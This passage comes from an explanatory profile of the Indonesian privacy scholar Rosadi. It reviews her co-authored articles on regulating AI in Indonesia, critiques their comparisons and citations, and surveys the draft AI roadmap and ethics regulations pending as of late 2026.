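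In September 2023 she took part in a seminar on the draft of that regulation, alongside an adviser to the communications ministry. The caption to a photograph of the speakers in Fajardin (2023) gives her title as "Prof", which suggests that she was a professor by the end of that month, although press captions sometimes get titles wrong.

She has also continued to write about the missing authority. A 2025 article with Sevina Aullia Putri and Betty Rubiati, listed in Garuda, compares the role of supervisory bodies in protecting children's data in Indonesia and South Korea. South Korea already has a working commission with a track record, while Indonesia's authority was provided for in law but had not been set up.

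### International work

The International Institute of Communications says that Rosadi is "currently" a member of the United Nations Privacy Advisory Group, but its profile of her probably predates the PDP Law, so she may no longer be one. The name and the abbreviation "PAG" match a group of experts that advised Global Pulse, a UN initiative on using large datasets for development and aid. Global Pulse had a laboratory in Jakarta, which would explain why it wanted an Indonesian privacy lawyer.

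The same profile lists her as a member of the "Asian Scholar Privacy Network", almost certainly the Asian Privacy Scholars Network, an academic group in which Greenleaf has been prominent. Her testimony relied on his research, including a count of 132 countries with data privacy laws. She also told the House that when she asked Angolan representatives at an international event why so many African countries had passed such laws, they answered that data was the business of the future.

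Her research partners had very different interests. Privacy International campaigns against surveillance, and the Citizen Lab investigates spyware and internet censorship. Alibaba is an e-commerce company that depends on customer data, and it had invested in Tokopedia, one of the companies whose breaches she raised in the House. The profile does not give the subject, dates or funding of her projects with them. It mentions research on how data localisation, the requirement to store data inside the country, affects Indonesian e-commerce, but does not connect this work to Alibaba or any other partner.

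## What has she written about regulating artificial intelligence?

Rosadi has co-written at least three articles on AI, two about finance and one about Indonesian AI rules in general. All three continue the approach of her privacy work, in which the state sets binding rules and companies add their own codes and standards. The latest, from August 2026, also calls for a national body to oversee AI, but is inconsistent about whether that body should be independent.

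### AI and privacy in finance

In *Protection of Data Privacy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Rosadi, Siti Yuniarti (Universitas Bina Nusantara) and Rizki Fauzi (Unpad) studied how AI affects privacy, especially in the financial sector. A Bank Indonesia law journal published the article in the year the PDP Law passed.

The article links privacy to control over personal information. AI can weaken that control even when a company collects data lawfully. For example, a bank customer may choose not to mention an illness, but a model could infer it from card payments to a clinic. A consent form listing the data the bank collects gives little protection here, because the customer never disclosed the illness. *The Algorithmic Alchemy*, a Bank Indonesia working paper by Harun, Kasiyanto and colleagues (2025), also covers risks in finance beyond privacy, such as biased algorithms, unequal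 treatment and "black box" systems, whose decisions outsiders cannot explain.

Rosadi and colleagues conclude that Indonesia should combine comprehensive rules with self-regulation to keep law and technology in balance. She proposed a similar hybrid for cloud computing in 2016. AI strengthens the case for self-regulation, because a bank knows far more about its own model than a legislator does. But self-regulation also becomes harder to trust, since customers and regulators cannot easily check what the bank tells them about the model.

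Damaris, Rosadi and Bratadana (2025) found in *Data Governance for Artificial Intelligence Implementation in the Financial Sector* that Indonesia's data rules needed to be more specific, easier to enforce and more adaptable. They also called for closer cooperation between the parties involved.

### Certainty against utility

The most detailed of the three articles is *Regulation Formulation of AI Utilization in Indonesia* (Basir, Walters and colleagues, 2026), published on 12 August 2026 in *Lex Scientia Law Review*. Mustofa Abdul Basir of Unpad is the first of its five authors and Rosadi is the third. The other three are Robert Walters, her co-author on earlier work; a communication scholar at Unpad; and a cybersecurity specialist at Monash University's Indonesian campus. The article's views are therefore joint, and nothing in it shows which parts Rosadi wrote.

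It is about a conflict between two aims of law, legal certainty and utility. Legal certainty means that people can know in advance what the law allows and who is responsible when something goes wrong. The authors base this aim on the legal theorist Hans Kelsen and on Article 28D of the Indonesian Constitution, which guarantees fair legal certainty. Utility means that law should bring society the greatest benefit, an idea they take from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. For AI, they would measure benefit by productivity, better public services, investment and new jobs. They connect these to Golden Indonesia 2045, the government's development vision for the centenary of independence.

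Basir and colleagues argue that detailed rules give certainty but soon become outdated and may hold back useful products. Flexible rules avoid these problems but leave companies unsure of their duties and citizens without protection. They propose "progressive certainty", a fixed legal structure whose details can change as the technology does. They draw on the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner, who thought that law works better when it makes companies and other institutions examine their own conduct than when it dictates every step.

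The conflict is real, but the article overstates it. A bank may invest more in AI once it knows what the law requires, and the authors themselves say that legal uncertainty raises doubts about using the technology. Bentham is also an odd choice to set against certainty, because he wanted complete written codes so that people could know the law and plan their lives around it.

### Three groups of countries

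Basir and colleagues compare eight jurisdictions and sort them into three groups.

| Group | Main idea | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Normative and rights-based | Precaution, human rights and fair algorithms | EU, Canada |
| Pragmatic and participatory | Flexible policy made with industry and others | US, UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore |
| Centralistic and instrumental | Political stability and national security | China |

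The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, bans a few uses such as social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk systems. Singapore relies on a voluntary framework and a voluntary testing tool, AI Verify. China has binding rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Rosadi and her co-authors place Indonesia's approach near those of Singapore, Japan and the UK, because it consists mostly of ethical guidance.

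Parts of this comparison were out of date when the article appeared. The article correctly says that the US had no single federal AI law, but it describes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an important foundation for broader US regulation. President Trump had revoked that order in January 2025. The article also credits Canada with enforceable safeguards under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was only a bill and lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. This leaves only the EU in the first group.

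The mistake about South Korea matters more. The article discusses the country's AI strategy and an older law on digital policy, but not its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act supports the AI industry and also sets binding duties for "high-impact" systems, including those that screen loan applications. South Korea was therefore already trying something close to the mixture the article recommends for Indonesia, and the article could have examined how it worked.

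The article's references are also unreliable. It cites Rosadi's 2016 article on cloud computing as the source for the priority sectors of Indonesia's 2020 AI strategy. It describes *Bridging regulation and reality*, by Pratama, Hapsari and Wulandari, as a comparison of European and Japanese rules, but that study compares Indonesia with Singapore. One footnote misspells Rosadi's name as "Rosidi". The legal argument does not depend on these references, but the article's factual claims are worth checking before repeating them.

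### What Indonesian law leaves out

Indonesia's main official text on AI ethics is Circular Letter No. 9 of 2023, which the communications minister issued in December 2023. Under the circular, companies and operators of electronic systems should respect values such as inclusivity, security, transparency, accountability and data protection, and AI should not make policy or decide matters concerning humanity. The circular is soft law, so it carries no penalty.

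The circular's definition of AI is also weak. It defines AI as a form of programming for "accurate data processing and/or analysis", according to *Indonesia*, a lawyers' guide to the country's AI rules (Gunadi, Timur and Miyata, 2026). Taken literally, this would exclude systems that make mistakes, which are the ones that most need rules.

Basir and colleagues call the PDP Law an important foundation, but find that it does not require audits of algorithms, deal with bias in data, or settle who is responsible for an autonomous system's decisions. They add that the ITE Law gives only a general framework and does not really regulate systems that learn.

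All three are gaps in the PDP Law, but other laws partly fill them. According to Gunadi and colleagues, a 2019 government regulation requires "electronic agents", programs that act automatically for someone, to have audit mechanisms and log their activities. The term arguably covers AI. The Consumer Protection Law bars businesses from discriminating between consumers, for instance by religion, region or wealth. An AI system is not a legal person in Indonesia, so liability for harm falls on the people and companies that design, deploy or use it.

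The PDP Law also includes a right to object to certain fully automated decisions and a duty to assess high-risk uses in advance, neither of which the article mentions. Still, nobody has to test whether a model treats groups fairly, and a victim may struggle to prove which company caused the harm.

The article also makes the stronger claim that anyone who misuses AI in Indonesia "cannot be sanctioned", even for violating someone's privacy. This is wrong as it stands. In the next sentence, the authors accept that the authorities can prosecute general crimes committed with AI. The PDP Law's own crimes, such as unlawfully disclosing personal data, apply whether or not the offender used AI. Indonesian courts have also decided a few cases involving AI, including some about deepfakes, as Gunadi and colleagues note. The authors probably mean that Indonesia has no offence specific to AI. That is true,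 but ordinary fraud law still covers a fraudster who uses a cloned voice. A special offence would matter mainly where AI causes harm that existing crimes do not cover.

### The proposal

Basir and colleagues propose a "hybrid" of binding law and soft law. Their proposal, set out across several sections of the article, amounts to five steps.

1. The law sets minimum duties for everyone, including transparency, accountability, data protection and respect for human rights.
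2. Stricter duties apply where the risk is higher. Systems that strongly affect fundamental rights, as in courts and health care, face strict regulation, while low-risk systems only follow technical standards. Companies must assess risks and report regularly.
3. Developers can try out new systems in a regulatory sandbox, a limited trial under official supervision before general release.
4. A national code of ethics adds guidance that the law does not enforce. It would draw on human rights, religious and social norms, and Pancasila, the five founding principles of the Indonesian state.
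5. A national oversight body certifies systems, audits algorithms and evaluates their effects on society.

Academics, companies, civil society and groups vulnerable to discrimination would help to write the rules.

The sandbox is the paper's main way of reconciling certainty and utility. A regulator can see how a product behaves before writing permanent rules for it, and the developer can test it without first meeting every requirement. Indonesia's Financial Services Authority (OJK) already tests AI-based financial products in a sandbox before they receive operating permits.

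Because a sandbox involves experimenting on real people, the proposal calls for each trial to be limited in proportion to its risk, with users' consent, independent oversight and a way to complain. A system may also behave differently after release, when it has more users and newer data, so the proposal is right to include later audits as well as trials.

### How it would apply to credit scoring

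Automated credit scoring shows what the proposal would add. The authors say that all Indonesian financial technology companies use AI to profile borrowers, and that these systems tend to reject people from marginalised groups without explanation. They cite a general review of research on financial risk, which is unlikely to support a claim about every company. But the problem is plausible, and lenders elsewhere have faced it.

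Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from cities and 40% from villages. Under the minimum duties, the lender would have to tell applicants that it uses AI, explain a rejection, name someone responsible for the decision, and protect the data used to score them.

Basir and colleagues name courts and health as high-risk areas for AI but do not classify credit. Credit scoring probably meets their test of a significant effect on rights, because a loan can decide whether a family keeps its business. The EU's AI Act also treats most scoring of individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk.

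An auditor could not tell from the two approval rates whether the model was unfair, because applicants from villages might default more often. Repayment records would help, but the lender has them only for people it approved. In a sandbox, the lender could make small loans to a random sample of the villagers it would normally reject. If they repaid as often as approved applicants from cities, the model would be underrating them. The article does not go into this detail, but being able to run such a trial is a good reason to test a scoring system in a sandbox.

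The code of ethics could then guide choices that the law leaves open, such as whether to use data from an applicant's phone contacts. The oversight body would certify the model and audit it again after release.

Much of this overlaps with existing rules. A rejected applicant can already object under the PDP Law if the decision was fully automated, and discrimination may violate consumer law. OJK has also published *Artificial Intelligence Governance for Indonesian Banking*, a guide with chapters on risk management, supervision and audit. The main additions would be a compulsory outside audit and a public body with the expertise to carry it out.

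The authors criticise the PDP Law for not settling who is responsible for automated decisions, but their proposal does not settle it either. If the lender bought the model from another company, the applicant would still not know which of them had to pay. The authors also do not say whether OJK or the new body would make the final decision if the two disagreed about a bank's model.

### Who would supervise AI?

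The article contradicts itself on whether the oversight body should be independent. Basir and colleagues ask for a National AI Authority that is "an independent body" in one passage, but in another they propose a special unit or agency under Komdigi, because the ministry already has authority over digital infrastructure and data governance. In the conclusion, they favour supervision by Komdigi through a specialised body.

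An agency inside a ministry can have some independence if, for example, its leaders serve fixed terms and the minister cannot overrule its decisions. The authors describe no such safeguards, but they say researchers should examine whether Komdigi has enough staff and coordinates well enough with other agencies to do the job.

The ministry also has a conflict of interest. According to the article, Komdigi uses AI to detect hoaxes and harmful content online, and false alarms may restrict freedom of expression. If the oversight body belonged to Komdigi, the ministry would in effect audit its own system. Rosadi made a similar argument in 2020, when she asked the House for an independent data protection commission. The 2026 article does not explain why AI oversight should be different. She may have changed her mind, or accepted a compromise with her co-authors.

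The proposed unit would also oversee personal data protection, a task the PDP Law already gives to a separate authority that answers to the president. Both bodies could then question a lender about the same credit model, unless the law divided the work between them.

### Indonesian AI rules in late 2026

By late November 2026, Indonesia had no binding regulation specifically on AI, although the government had been planning one for years. Its national AI strategy, published in July 2020, runs to 2045 and covers ethics and policy, talent, data and infrastructure, and industrial research. The priority sectors are health, bureaucratic reform, education and research, food security, and mobility and smart cities. According to Gunadi and colleagues, the government meant to make the strategy binding through a presidential regulation but made no significant progress.

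The government is preparing two presidential regulations, one for an AI roadmap covering 2026 to 2029 and one on AI ethics. Both have taken longer than planned. Suhenda (2025), in *Slow regulation raises concerns over Indonesia’s AI push*, reported that the ministry intended to send the roadmap in September 2025 to the State Secretariat, which handles the president's regulations. According to Antara News' *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology* (2026), the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said on 11 June 2026 that a revised draft regulation was complete and with the State Secretariat. The ministry had adjusted it after consulting companies in the US and aimed to release it in 2026.

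In October the government still described both the roadmap and the ethics rules as work in progress, according to Wicaksono's *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (2026) and Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026). At the end of the month the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, warned that errors by AI agents with the power to make banking decisions could cause large losses or even economic chaos. He said Indonesia was relying for the time being on existing laws such as the ITE Law and the PDP Law. On 23 November, *В Индонезии формируют национальную модель управления ИИ* (2026), in the Russian trade publication Открытые системы, still called the risk-based regulation a draft.

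The roadmap mainly promotes the use of AI. Widianto's *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs* (2026) describes it as a plan for ministries and regional governments to adopt the technology for economic growth, especially in the president's priority programmes, which include a free-meal scheme worth 15 billion US dollars. Patria explained in Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026) that the roadmap covers only a few years because AI changes too fast for a ten-year policy. Rosadi and her co-authors make much the same argument for adaptable rules.

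The draft on ethics is closer to their proposal. Gunadi and colleagues write that it sets out the responsibilities of users, developers and ministries, divides AI uses into levels of risk, and requires measures to reduce those risks. Businesses would periodically assess their own systems and report the results to the authorities. But the regulation will probably not require formal audits, so the lender with the doubtful credit model would largely be checking that model itself.

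A presidential regulation also cannot create a crime. The Jakarta Post's September editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argued that executive orders and administrative decrees were not enough for such a consequential technology. If the president signs both drafts, prosecutors will still have to rely on the PDP Law, the ITE Law and general criminal law when someone misuses AI.
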